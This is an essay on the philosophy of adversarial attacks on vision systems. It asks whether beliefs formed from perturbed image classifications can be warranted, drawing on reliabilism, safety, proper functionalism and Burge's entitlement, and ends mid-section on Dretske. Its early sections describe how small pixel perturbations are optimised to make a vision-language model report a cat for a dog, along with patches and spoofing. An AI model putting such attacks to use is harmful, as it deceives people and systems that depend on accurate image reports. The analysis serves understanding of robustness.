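# Whether adversarial perturbations can produce warranted beliefs in vision systems

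## What the question asks

A vision system is a program that takes in an image and reports what it shows. One example is Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, gave it an altered photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps. They had changed each pixel value by at most 4 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 1.6% of the range, and a person would still see a dog. The model named a cat as the main object. In separate conversations, it answered that there was a cat in the image and that there was no dog, and its detailed description placed a tabby cat on the steps.

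The dog was not an isolated case. Across 469 pairs of images, Zhang and colleagues got the full replacement (the model names the new thing, confirms it and denies the old one) 38% of the time with a change of this size. They had complete access to the model's internals and did not require the altered images to survive compression or resizing. The 38% figure therefore shows how small a change can be enough, but it is a poor guide to how easily an outsider could do the same to a product.

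The model's report was false, but that does not settle whether the report, or a belief somebody forms from it, was *warranted*. Warrant is what makes a belief good to hold when the aim is truth, and people can reasonably hold false beliefs. For example, someone who takes a wax apple in a fruit bowl for a real one is mistaken but need not have been careless. The deceived model, or its user, may be in the same position. But the model may never have registered dogs and cats, only patterns of pixels that usually go with them, in which case it is less clear that there is anything to be warranted.

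### Kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually small or innocuous to people, that is chosen to change a system's output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that the true class must stay the same, meaning that a human would still classify the picture correctly. This rules out replacing a dog in the picture with a cat, because "cat" would then be the right answer. It also makes human judgement the standard for what a picture shows, which is open to dispute.

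It is far easier for an attacker to make a vision system give any false report than a particular one. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tried both in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, testing four openly available models with 1,000 randomly paired images and changes of up to 5% of the pixel range. They made one model, Granite-Vision, describe a military tank as an ambulance, and they got the description they had chosen in 41% of pairs on that model but only 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. When the description only had to stop matching the original, they succeeded at least about 93% of the time on all four models.

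An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed or pasted pattern that changes a system's output wherever it appears in the scene. People can see it, but they take it for decoration or litter. Physical spoofing is a wider category that involves deceiving a system through objects, light or signals in the world, without editing its files. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Buckner describes an example in which face-recognition software mistook a female researcher wearing patterned spectacles for a male colleague 88% of the time. The categories overlap, since a patch stuck to a wall is also physical spoofing, while one pasted into an image file is not.

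A deepfake is an image, video or voice that a learned model has made or altered to pass for a recording. The EU AI Act's definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers content that looks like real people, things, places, organisations or events, if a person would wrongly take it to be genuine. A deepfake therefore has to be able to fool a person, whatever it does to machines, unlike a small perturbation such as the one in the dog photograph, which fools only the machine.

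### Why small changes are enough

The standard way to state the attacker's problem is as a search under a limit. Let $x$ be the image, which to the computer is a long list of numbers, and let $\delta$ be the change to it. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, t)$$

where $t$ is what the attacker wants the system to report and $L$, the loss, is a number that falls as the system gets closer to $t$. The condition under "min" means that no single entry of $\delta$ may be larger than the bound $\epsilon$. In the case of the dog, $\epsilon$ was 4/255 and $t$ was a photograph of a cat. The loss compared the model's internal encoding of the altered dog with its encoding of the cat, position by position, and the search adjusted the pixels over 500 small steps.

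Such a search can succeed under so tight a bound because many small changes add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the arithmetic for the simplest case, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the classifier answers "stop sign" whenever the total is above zero, and a picture with 10,000 grey values (100 by 100) scores 1. An attacker who may change each value by 0.02 lowers the values that have a positive weight and raises those that have a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The score drops from 1 to −1, and the classifier no longer answers "stop sign".

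If the same changes have random signs, most of them cancel, because a sum of $n$ random steps typically grows only with the square root of $n$. Their total effect here is typically about 100 × 0.0002, or 0.02. The score stays close to 1, and the noise would need fifty times its typical effect to bring it to zero. So a classifier can be steady under random noise and still fail under a chosen change of the same size per pixel. The gap grows with the number of inputs, and at a million inputs the total is 200 for aligned signs and typically about 0.2 for random ones.

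Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the digits wrong at first, and 99% wrong after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, with the signs aligned. That shift is much larger than the dog's, though people could still read the digits easily.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker can instead use the signs of the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear case. More than a decade later, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing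 one disturbs others. In toy models, they could control robustness by controlling superposition, and vice versa. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition. The arithmetic above holds for a linear score whichever account of deep networks is right.

### The sign and the pixels

When a camera photographs a stop sign, the sign is the distal cause of the image, and the grid of numbers that reaches the network is the proximal input. Daylight, a lens, a sensor and compression software come between the two. If the sign is photographed again at dusk, or from ten paces further back, nearly every number changes while the sign stays the same. A system that registers the sign ought to give the same output both times. An adversarial edit to the file barely changes the numbers and leaves the sign as it was, yet it changes the output.

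Attacks enter this chain at different points. Editing the image file does not change the distal cause. A sticker on a sign does change it, though only on the surface, and the camera then records the altered sign accurately. A deepfake may have no distal cause of the kind the picture suggests, because no such person ever stood in front of a camera.

Whether the system's states are about the sign or only about the numbers is a question for theories of representation. *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (Graham 2019) sets out one such theory, on which a perceptual state gets its content partly from the long history of causal interaction between states of that type and things in the wider environment. The dog photograph poses a problem for determining content from the causes of a single report. Zhang and colleagues computed their perturbation from a photograph of a cat, so a cat figured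 in the causal history of the answer "cat", even though the animal in the picture was a dog.

### Whose belief

The belief in question might be the vision system's own, if any pattern of activity in the system, including its output, amounts to a belief. Or it might belong to a person who relies on that output.

A classifier may not believe anything. Burge holds in *Entitlement* that warrant attaches to propositional states, such as the belief that there is a dog on the steps, and to the transitions that lead to them. He thinks perceptual states are not propositional, so they can be accurate or inaccurate but not true or false. When a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, its output seems closer to a perceptual state, or to a thermometer reading, than to a belief. Qwen3-VL is a harder case, both because it answers in words and because its answers about the cat were consistent across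 separate conversations. But in 42% of the image pairs at the same size of change, the model confirmed the new object yet failed to name it as the main one, or failed to deny the old one, and it is hard to say what someone who gave those answers would believe.

A classifier's inability to give reasons does not settle whether it can have warranted beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, Burge allows that young children and some animals have warrant for what they perceive, though they cannot argue for it. He calls warrant without reasons "entitlement." So if anything disqualifies the classifier, it is more likely that it lacks beliefs than that it cannot defend them. Even someone who won't call the classifier's state a belief can ask whether that state came from a process that ordinarily gets things right, and whether it is about the thing in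 front of the camera.

Users certainly have beliefs. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, treats a model's output as evidence for its user, and trust in the model as taking that evidence to be enough for belief. The output is most like an instrument reading or human testimony, but neither comparison is perfect, because people understand the computations behind most scientific instruments and can hold a witness to account. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), people who rely on machine learning implicitly adopt reliabilism, the view that a belief's warrant depends on whether it comes from a process that mostly yields truths.

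Whether the user's belief is warranted depends largely on what other evidence the user has. Someone who can also see the photograph can tell that it shows a dog, and this evidence is a defeater because it removes whatever warrant the word "cat" had supplied. Someone who receives only the text has no such evidence, and may have found the model right nearly every time over months of use, which is a respectable basis for a belief even if the model itself believes nothing.

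### Two uses of "warrant"

Philosophers use "warrant" in two ways, and the choice between them settles some cases by definition. For Alvin Plantinga, warrant is whatever turns true belief into knowledge. Graham points out that, in this sense, no false belief can be warranted, and neither can a true belief that falls short of knowledge. A user who relied on the model's output and falsely believed the image showed a cat would therefore lack warrant, however sensible it was to trust the model.

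Burge and Graham use "warrant" to mean something that contributes to knowledge without guaranteeing it. Warrant is a good route to truth, but it doesn't always lead there, so a false belief can be warranted. Burge says explicitly that a warranted belief counts as knowledge only if it is also true and is not a "Gettier" case, in which a well-supported belief is true only by luck.

Unless Plantinga is named, "warrant" here means warrant as Burge and Graham use the word, because whether a false report is warranted is an open question only in their sense. This definition does not establish that a deceived believer has warrant. Theories that use it still differ over whether the process must be reliable in the believer's current environment or in the normal conditions under which the process was formed.

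### Four situations

The dog photograph is the simplest case, in which someone alters the input and the output is false. The question is whether a belief that is false because someone tampered with the input can be as well founded as one that is false through ordinary bad luck.

An altered input can also lead to a true output. Suppose a camera watches a yard, and an attacker edits the frame so that the system labels a dog as a cat. If a cat happens to be asleep behind the shed, the user's belief that there is a cat in the yard is true. Vandenburgh uses the old example of a stopped clock. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 gets the right time if it is 8:14, but the clock would have shown the same time at noon. Such a belief is not knowledge, so it has no warrant in Plantinga's sense. In Burge's sense, it may well have some warrant but fall short of knowledge because it is true by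 luck.

Another case is an unaltered photograph in a queue where many of the other pictures are fakes. The system's report is true, and everything between the object and the report worked as it should. Vassilev and colleagues relate that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Honest applicants were using the same service. Suppose a system is right about 95% of unaltered pictures and wrong about every altered one. If one picture in a thousand is altered, it is right 94.9% of the time overall. If four in ten are, it is right 57% of the time. The honest applicant's picture is the same in both cases, and the system processes it the same way. Whether the user's belief comes from a reliable process therefore seems to depend on which other pictures one counts. Philosophers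 know this difficulty from the example of one real barn among painted façades.

In the remaining situation, a perturbation may carry information about the target, the class towards which the attacker is pushing the system. The change that makes a system classify a dog as a cat looks like noise to people, if they can see it at all. Buckner reviews experiments which suggest that patterns of this kind also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict the right label there. If so, the model was responding to a genuine sign of cats that somebody had added to an image with no cat in it. Buckner adds that some of these patterns may be artefacts, products of the interaction between an instrument and the world, like the change in pitch of a train's horn as the train goes by. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect concludes that the horn itself has changed its note, while one who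 understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed. The same pattern in an image might likewise mislead one user and give another good evidence, depending on what each knows about how it got there.

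## Fake barns and deceived perceivers: how theories of warrant judge a false appearance

The philosopher Alvin Goldman published the fake barn example in 1976. A man drives through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. He is right, and his eyesight is good, but he would have believed the same about any of the façades. Many philosophers conclude that he does not know he is looking at a barn.

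In Fred Dretske's 1970 example, a zoo visitor correctly takes the animals in the zebra enclosure for zebras, but would not have noticed if the zoo had used mules painted with stripes instead. The zoo has no painted mules, so the deception is only a possibility, whereas the barn façades actually stand along the road. In the stopped-clock case, the trouble is in the mechanism, because the hands no longer have any connection with the time.

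The deceived perceiver is fooled much more thoroughly. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham describes two people, Norma and Vicki. Norma walks around a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is Norma's psychological duplicate, and everything looks the same to her, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds signals to her senses. Her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and she has no way to find out.

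Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used a case of this kind, with a demon as the deceiver, against reliabilism in 1983. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives their argument in two premises: the victim is no less justified in her beliefs than an ordinary perceiver, and the processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable. It follows that a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it. ("Justified" in this debate mostly means what "warranted" means here.)

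### A barn-recognising network

Suppose an insurer uses a network to sort photographs of farms by whether they show a barn. Its engineers trained it on correctly labelled photographs, and it correctly classifies 97% of new photographs of the same kind. A clerk sees only the network's output, which has proved right for months, so when the output is "barn", the clerk believes there is a barn on the farm.

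The four situations described earlier then look like this:

- The altered farmhouse: an attacker alters a photograph of a farmhouse, on a farm with no barn, and the network reports "barn".
- The hidden barn: the attacker does the same to a photograph of another farmhouse, but this farm does have a barn, which stands behind the house where the camera could not see it.
- The honest photograph: an unaltered picture of a real barn arrives in a batch where the attacker has altered most of the others.
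- The borrowed pattern: the attacker takes a photograph of a farm with no barn and adds a faint pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs of barns, where it helps to predict the label.

The clerk's belief is true about the hidden barn and the honest photograph, and false about the other two.

### Reliability here and in normal worlds

In its simplest form, process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) explains that a process is usually considered reliable if it yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant range of situations. Vicki's beliefs fail this test if the relevant situations are those in her own world. The driver's eyesight is reliable over his lifetime but not along this road, so whether his belief is justified depends on how much of his life one counts.

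The clerk is in the same position as the driver. As with the identity checks described earlier, the clerk's success rate depends on how many pictures the attacker alters. If seven in ten are altered and the network is wrong about all of those, the clerk is right only 29% of the time. Reliabilists assess the process rather than the single picture, so the altered farmhouse and the unaltered photograph get the same verdict if they arrive in the same batch. Reliabilists also have to say how narrowly to describe the process, and altered stop signs make this a practical problem.

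Some reliabilists accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified but call them blameless. Beddor compares her to a driver doing 61 in a 60 zone whose speedometer has just failed and shows 59. The driver has broken the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that this is enough, since it is hard to see what else a deceived perceiver should believe. If she seems to be sipping coffee, it would be odd for her to deny it, or even to suspend judgement. Part of the sympathy for Vicki may come from her having no way to check. The clerk could check by opening the photograph, so that part of the sympathy does not extend to people who rely on a network.

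In 1986, Goldman replied by measuring reliability in "normal worlds", the possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so Vicki's beliefs are justified. He gave up this view two years later. Graham recounts that Goldman found no good way to say which general beliefs count, or whose. Cohen had also devised a counterexample in which creatures live in a world with "clairvoyance waves", which they detect as accurately as people detect light. Their beliefs could surely be justified, yet clairvoyance is unreliable in any world that fits our beliefs.

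The view looks even worse when applied to a classifier. Beddor remarks that ordinary people have no beliefs about how reliable an imaginary temperature-reading brain implant would be, so normal worlds cannot settle whether the implant's owner is justified. Many people have no beliefs about the reliability of barn classifiers either. If the public came to think that most images are altered, the normal worlds would change, and the clerk would lose justification even though the network and the photographs had stayed the same.

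### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended safety as a condition on knowledge. In Beddor's formulation, a person's belief is knowledge only if it is true in all the nearest possible worlds where that person holds it by the same method. A possible world is a way things could have been, and the nearest ones differ least from how things are.

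The driver's belief is unsafe because he could easily have been looking at a façade. The belief based on the stopped clock is also unsafe, because its reader could easily have looked a minute later and got the time wrong. The visitor's belief about the zebras is safe in an ordinary zoo, where nobody is likely to disguise a mule as a zebra. Vicki's beliefs fail because they are false, as do the clerk's beliefs about the altered farmhouse and the borrowed pattern. The belief about the hidden barn is true but unsafe, because the attack would have produced the same answer with no barn behind the house. The belief based on the honest photograph is also unsafe, because an altered picture could easily have been in its place.

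Under Robert Nozick's rival condition, sensitivity, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The visitor would still believe that the animals were not painted mules if they were, and the clerk would still believe that a photograph was unaltered if someone had altered it. Both beliefs therefore fail Nozick's test, though they can be safe if deception is a remote possibility. So someone who requires sensitivity will say that the clerk never knows a photograph is unaltered merely from the network's answer, even in an office that no one has ever attacked.

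Safety does not settle whether a belief is warranted. A safe belief is true by definition, but a false belief can be warranted in the sense used here. The clerk's belief about the honest photograph is also warranted but unsafe, and it fails to be knowledge because of what is in the other files.

### Working properly in the wrong place

Plantinga tried to say what kind of working order, and what kind of surroundings, knowledge requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, he held roughly that a belief has warrant if it meets four conditions:

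1. The faculties that produced it are working properly.
2. They are aimed at producing true beliefs.
3. Their design is good, meaning that beliefs formed this way in the intended environment are very likely to be true.
4. The believer is in that sort of environment.

Vicki fails only the last condition. The driver seems to meet all four, since human eyesight is suited to the countryside. Plantinga came to accept that such a belief could still be true by accident, so he added a condition that the local circumstances must also be favourable. He has proposed several accounts of "favourable" and withdrawn some of them. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, interprets the added condition as a safety condition. Under that condition, the clerk has no warrant in Plantinga's sense in any of the four situations. Michael Bergmann instead drops the requirement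 of a suitable environment, so Vicki's beliefs can be justified on his account of justification.

Burge reaches a similar conclusion about Vicki from the theory mentioned earlier, on which a perceptual state owes its content partly to a history of causal interaction with the environment. Normal conditions are those that help explain how the state got that content. If the state is reliable in those conditions, it warrants the beliefs a person forms from it, even if the person enters abnormal conditions without noticing. Burge argues that reliability under other conditions is an accident relative to the nature of the state, so it does not affect warrant.

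Graham accepts Burge's conclusion but not his argument for it. He imagines a "bounded" reliabilist, who accepts everything Burge says about the nature of perceptual states and still holds that warrant lapses outside normal conditions. Burge argues from the platitude that warranted beliefs can be false, but some errors happen in normal conditions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of how the visual system ordinarily works. The bounded reliabilist can allow warrant for those errors and deny it for errors due to distorting mirrors or vats. Warrant could also survive a few errors without surviving when nearly every belief is false.

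Saying that Vicki's perception would be reliable if she were back in the park does not help, because we would still have to explain why reliability in one place should count in another. Graham compares it to the Scottish banknotes in his wallet, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in a New Jersey café.

Graham explains this by dividing warrant into grades. A belief has the first grade if it comes from the normal functioning of a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions. It has the second if the believer is also in normal conditions. Vicki's perception is like a car on a mechanic's lift, which can be in perfect order although it cannot take anybody anywhere, so her beliefs have only the first grade. Graham thinks this grade deserves to count as warrant because "normal functioning" means working in the way that produced true beliefs when the capacity acquired its function, so the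 standard Vicki's perceptual system meets can only be understood by reference to accuracy.

The bounded reliabilist can reply that part of a route to truth doesn't count as a route to truth. But once we distinguish the two grades, both sides agree about what Vicki has and what she lacks, and much of the remaining dispute is about which grade to call warrant. An insurer deciding whether to rely on the network needs the second grade, while the first is more useful to someone looking for a fault in the network after a mistake.

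The altered farmhouse is also an easier case than the vat, because the network makes one mistake and still answers correctly about other farms. A critic who denies Vicki warrant because nearly all her beliefs are false can still grant it to the clerk.

Burge requires the capacity to be working well on the occasion, and he excludes beliefs that depend on a malfunction or an intrusion from outside. An altered photograph seems not to be such an intrusion, because the attacker changes only what the network receives, and the network performs the same calculations on it as on any other picture. The alteration is more like a distorting mirror than a blow to the head. The case for calling it an intrusion would be much stronger if the attacker had changed the network's weights.

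Hamid Vahid objects that Burge's account does not allow for unwarranted perceptual beliefs produced by a system that is working properly, as an adequate account must. Altschul, Brueckner and Buford (2014), in *Vahid, Burge, and Perceptual Entitlement*, answer with numerous examples of such beliefs that fit Burge's account. Burge's example of the rabbit, which Graham discusses, seems to be another. A rabbit's visual system may signal danger far more often than there is any, because a needless dash does less harm than a missed predator. The system works as it should, but its signals are unreliable even in normal conditions, so they give no warrant. Engineers can build a similar network by penalising missed barns so heavily in training that most of its "barn" reports are false. On Burge's account, those reports would not be warranted in any environment, so there would be no warrant for an attacker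 to remove.

### Appearances alone

Internalists think justification depends on how things seem to the believer and whether the belief is a proper response to that, not on the environment. Cohen argued that a person whose belief suits the available evidence is not responsible for circumstances they cannot know about. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded from the demon case that reliability has nothing to do with justification. On this view, Vicki is as justified as Norma, and the clerk, who has the same reasons and sees the same word on the screen each time, is equally justified in all four situations.

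This view has a drawback if the vendor is a fraud. Suppose a company sells the insurer a network that answers at random, along with a convincing but invented record of success. On the clerk's first morning, the evidence supports trusting the network, so an internalist would call the resulting beliefs justified. No reliabilist would, because there are no conditions, past or present, in which the network identifies barns reliably. Internalism is also hard to apply to the network itself, because it is doubtful that anything *seems* true to a classifier.

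### The verdicts together

The table shows whether the belief that there is a barn on the farm is warranted under each theory. The rows on function are based on the assumptions that the network has a function and normal conditions, and that the network and the clerk can be treated as one process.

| Theory | Altered farmhouse (false) | Hidden barn (true) | Honest photograph (true) | Borrowed pattern (false) |
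|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process reliabilism | Warranted if alterations are rare | Warranted if alterations are rare | Warranted only if one counts more than this batch | Warranted if alterations are rare |
| Reliability in normal worlds | Warranted if our general beliefs imply that such networks are reliable | The same | The same | The same |
| Safety (a condition on knowledge) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
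| Proper function in a suitable environment (Plantinga's "warrant") | No warrant | No warrant | No warrant, because of the local circumstances | No warrant |
| Entitlement that survives abnormal conditions | Warranted | Warranted, but not knowledge | Warranted | Warranted |
| Two grades of warrant | First grade only | First grade only | Both grades, but unsafe | First grade only |
| Internalism | Warranted | Warranted | Warranted | Warranted |

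The row on entitlement needs a qualification. The clerk has the network's record as a reason for the belief, so the clerk's warrant would be what Burge calls justification rather than entitlement. Burge also thinks that perceptual states, unlike beliefs, can have only an analogue of warrant, which comes from being reliable and from a well-functioning system. If the network's state is closer to a perception than to a belief, it could have at most this analogue.

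Under the two-grade theory, only the belief formed from the honest photograph has both grades of warrant, and only if the fakes count as part of the neighbourhood rather than the conditions. Graham treats safety as a separate, higher grade, so a true belief can come from normal functioning in normal conditions and still be unsafe. Here, light from a real barn reached a working camera, and the network processed the image as usual. The fakes in the batch mean the network could easily have been wrong, but they don't change how it formed this belief.

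The case of the borrowed pattern is less clear than the table suggests. If the pattern sometimes appears by chance in photographs of farms without barns, the network will make the same mistake without an attacker. Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, that would be an ordinary error in normal conditions, so the belief would have both grades. Under attack the belief has only one, even though the pixels may be identical.

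### Can training give a network a function?

People give things functions by designing them. Beddor's example is a petrol gauge, which has the function of indicating the fuel level because somebody designed it to. The barn network has a function in this sense as soon as its engineers decide what it is for.

Graham relies on a historical account, on which a thing has a function if it exists partly because earlier things of its kind, or earlier stages of the same thing, had a certain effect. Hearts, for example, exist because past hearts pumped blood. Among the sources of such functions, he includes natural selection, trial-and-error learning, and the process by which a brain keeps some neurons and prunes others.

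He does not discuss artificial networks there, but training seems to fit the general formula. A program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network has its final weights because earlier adjustments improved its answers. Training fits Justin Garson's stricter definition, which Graham also discusses, less well. Garson requires that an activity led to a trait being reproduced or retained over others in a population, and training usually adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. But engineers do select from a population, in the ordinary sense, when they train several networks and keep the most accurate.

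If training does give the network a function, its normal conditions are those in which it acquired that function, with photographs like the ones in the training set. Engineers can change these conditions by adding altered photographs with correct labels to the training set. If the network learns to classify them, alterations of that kind become normal for it. A mistake about such a photograph would then be an ordinary error, and the clerk's false belief could have the second grade of warrant as well as the first.

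Judging a network by its design can also give a different result from judging it by its training. Suppose the insurer ordered the network to catch dishonest customers, but the engineers trained it only on honest photographs. Attacks are among the conditions it was meant for, and it is unreliable there, so its reports may lack even the first grade if we judge it by its design, though they keep that grade if we judge it by its training, which makes attacks abnormal. Graham notes that with conscious design the purpose, the plan and the intended circumstances are independent of each other, whereas a function that comes from history requires past success. Someone who wants warrant to survive an attack therefore has good reason to prefer the historical account. But that account also makes the first grade rather easy to get, because the narrower the training set, the more of the network's failures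 its developer can attribute to abnormal conditions.

History matters here, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Sosa used Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a perfect duplicate of Davidson that lightning accidentally creates from a dead tree. It seems that Swampman could have warranted beliefs, although neither a designer nor evolution gave his brain a function. Similarly, a random-number generator might by chance produce exactly the barn network's weights. The resulting network would give the same answers as the trained one, but at first it would have no function, whereas a copy of the trained file would have one. Graham thinks that Swampman could quickly acquire functions, because his organs would be keeping him alive. The accidental network might acquire one if people kept using it because its answers were right.

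None of this determines whether the training selected for detecting barns or some pattern that usually comes with them. That depends on what the network's states are about.

### Likely attacks and merely possible ones

Vandenburgh thinks that users should ask for knowledge, not just reliability. His main example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues in 2021, is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The negative and positive images came from different collections, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It might still be right most of the time in a hospital, but partly because of how the patient happened to stand. The model did worse when DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients.

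Vandenburgh uses a well-known legal example to show why a good average is not enough. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, so a Blue Bus probably caused a given crash, but a court could not hold the company liable without investigating further. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies every patient as disease-free is right 98% of the time but detects no cases. Vandenburgh concludes that people should believe a model's outputs without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know that the outputs are correct.

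Burge agrees that statistics can fall short of knowledge but allows that they can give warrant. Someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a random draw are red is warranted in believing that the first will be red, though they may not know that it will be. So the X-ray model could give a doctor a warranted belief about a patient even if Vandenburgh is right that the doctor lacks knowledge.

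Vandenburgh argues that a model open to adversarial attack can still give knowledge, because people are open to attack too. A good liar can fool a listener, and a zoo could paint its mules to look like zebras, yet people learn things from testimony and from zoos. He argues that using a model undermines knowledge when attacks are sufficiently likely. A user can deal with this by making the model robust or by keeping attackers away from its inputs. Where the user can control neither the inputs nor the attackers, as on social media, robustness may be necessary. He adds that fabricated news stories and photographs could turn such places into a real version of Goldman's countryside.

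The belief about the altered farmhouse is false, so it isn't knowledge, however likely an attack was. But the likelihood of attack matters to whether beliefs about unaltered photographs are knowledge. Suppose that one in five unaltered photographs shows a barn and the network classifies all of them correctly. Suppose also that the attacker alters only pictures of farms without barns and always gets the answer "barn". If one photograph in a thousand is altered, about 0.5% of the "barn" reports are false. If one in ten is altered, 36% of the "barn" reports are false, though the network is still right 90% of the time overall, so a clerk who knew only the overall accuracy would greatly overestimate the reliability of those reports.

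Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby when its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. He doesn't specify the threshold, and the result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, attacks may account for 36% of the "barn" reports while no single kind accounts for more than 1%. The attacks would destroy the clerk's knowledge if they were counted as one possibility, but might not if each kind were counted separately. Counting them together seems more sensible, because the clerk will be wrong whichever attack it is.

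A harder problem is that the same threshold weakens another of Vandenburgh's examples. He says that a model that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background could be very reliable and still unsafe, because it would mistake a warbler in front of water for a gull. But if warblers hardly ever appear in front of water, that possibility is as improbable as an attack on a secure system, and the threshold should treat it as just as remote. He argues that bird and background are separate because one can change either without changing the other. But one can also change the pixels of a photograph without changing the barn. If the ease of making such a change makes the warbler in front of water a nearby possibility, it seems to make the attack one too.

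The distinction between likely and merely possible attacks can still hold, but only if Vandenburgh relaxes his requirements for a safe prediction. He already allows a model to use an irrelevant feature if its answer would be right without it. But he also requires that background features could not trigger the same answer where the thing itself is absent. His threshold supports only the weaker requirement that they be unlikely to do so where people use the model. The X-ray example would still hold, because patients do stand a few centimetres higher or lower from one day to the next, but the gull example would hold only where warblers often visit the water.

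The likelihood of attack can also change once people start relying on a network. Vandenburgh mentions research on how people alter their behaviour when they learn how an algorithm works. Nobody gains much by fooling a barn classifier until an insurer begins to pay claims based on its reports. The insurer may be slow to notice an attack, since a successful one produces a report that looks like any other. If attacks become common, the clerk can lose the ability to know that an unaltered photograph shows a barn, even though nothing has alerted the clerk to the change. Once the clerk hears about the attacks, that information is a defeater, and the warrant for trusting a bare "barn" report also weakens or disappears.

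## The toad and the stop sign detector: what a detector's state is about

A network's "barn" state might be about barns, or only about a pattern that usually comes with them. Philosophers have long debated this kind of problem, mostly using the example of frogs and toads, which snap at small moving shapes whether or not the shapes are edible.

### Cardboard worms

The neurobiologist Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises experiments that began in the early 1960s. He and his colleagues moved black shapes in a circle around a common toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them as it would towards prey. A stripe moving lengthwise, like a crawling worm, attracted the toad, and longer stripes attracted it more, up to a point. The same stripe moving broadside on, which the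 laboratory called the "anti-worm", hardly ever attracted it. Small squares also attracted the toad, but it avoided large ones.

Certain cells in the toad's midbrain have the same preference. Ewert's group recorded from them in freely moving toads. When the worm-like stripe entered the part of the scene a cell covers, the cell's firing rose sharply, and the toad turned towards the stripe just after the peak. For the anti-worm, the cell fired once or twice and the toad sat still. When the researchers destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells, both the cells and the toad stopped responding differently to worm and anti-worm. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains the cells made toads behave as if they had seen prey. Young toads have the preference as soon as they leave the tadpole stage, before they have caught anything.

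Biologists know what sets off this state and what it makes the toad do, but they could still disagree about what it means. It might mean "food", "worm" (or "fly", in the frog's case), "small thing moving lengthwise" or just "such-and-such a pattern of light". Ewert advises against calling the cells worm detectors, since they respond to other things too, and prefers "prey detectors". But he defines prey by what toads try to catch, which includes cardboard, so his term doesn't settle whether the state is about food or shape.

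### What makes an output an error

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this leaves no room for error. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Small foxes are then among the causes of thoughts of that type, so if such thoughts are about whatever causes them, hers means "cat or small fox" and is true. The cause of any other mistake would become part of the meaning in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because of the "or".

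The altered farmhouse that the network reported as a barn raises the same problem. If the state means whatever produces it, then it means "barn, or farmhouse with these pixels changed", and the network was right. A theory can count an adversarial output as an error only if it excludes some of the state's causes from the state's meaning, and statistics alone cannot determine which causes to exclude. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about reading the contents of neural networks, gives the example of a classifier that labels a raccoon "cat". The statistical link between the state and the pictures covers that raccoon as well as the cats, and the label is wrong only by our standard that it should go to cats.

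Our standard may be enough for the insurer's clerk. The report uses the English word "barn", so it is false if there is no barn, whatever the network's inner states are about. A stopped clock's display is wrong in the same way. It is harder to say whether the network's own state is wrong, as a toad's state presumably can be without anyone to interpret it. The answer matters for the theories of warrant that Burge and Graham defend, because Burge and Graham judge a perceptual state by how reliably it is accurate, which depends on what it is about. If the network's state meant only "this pattern is present", it would be accurate about the altered photograph, and there would be no false state whose warrant we could ask about.

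### Dretske: information and function

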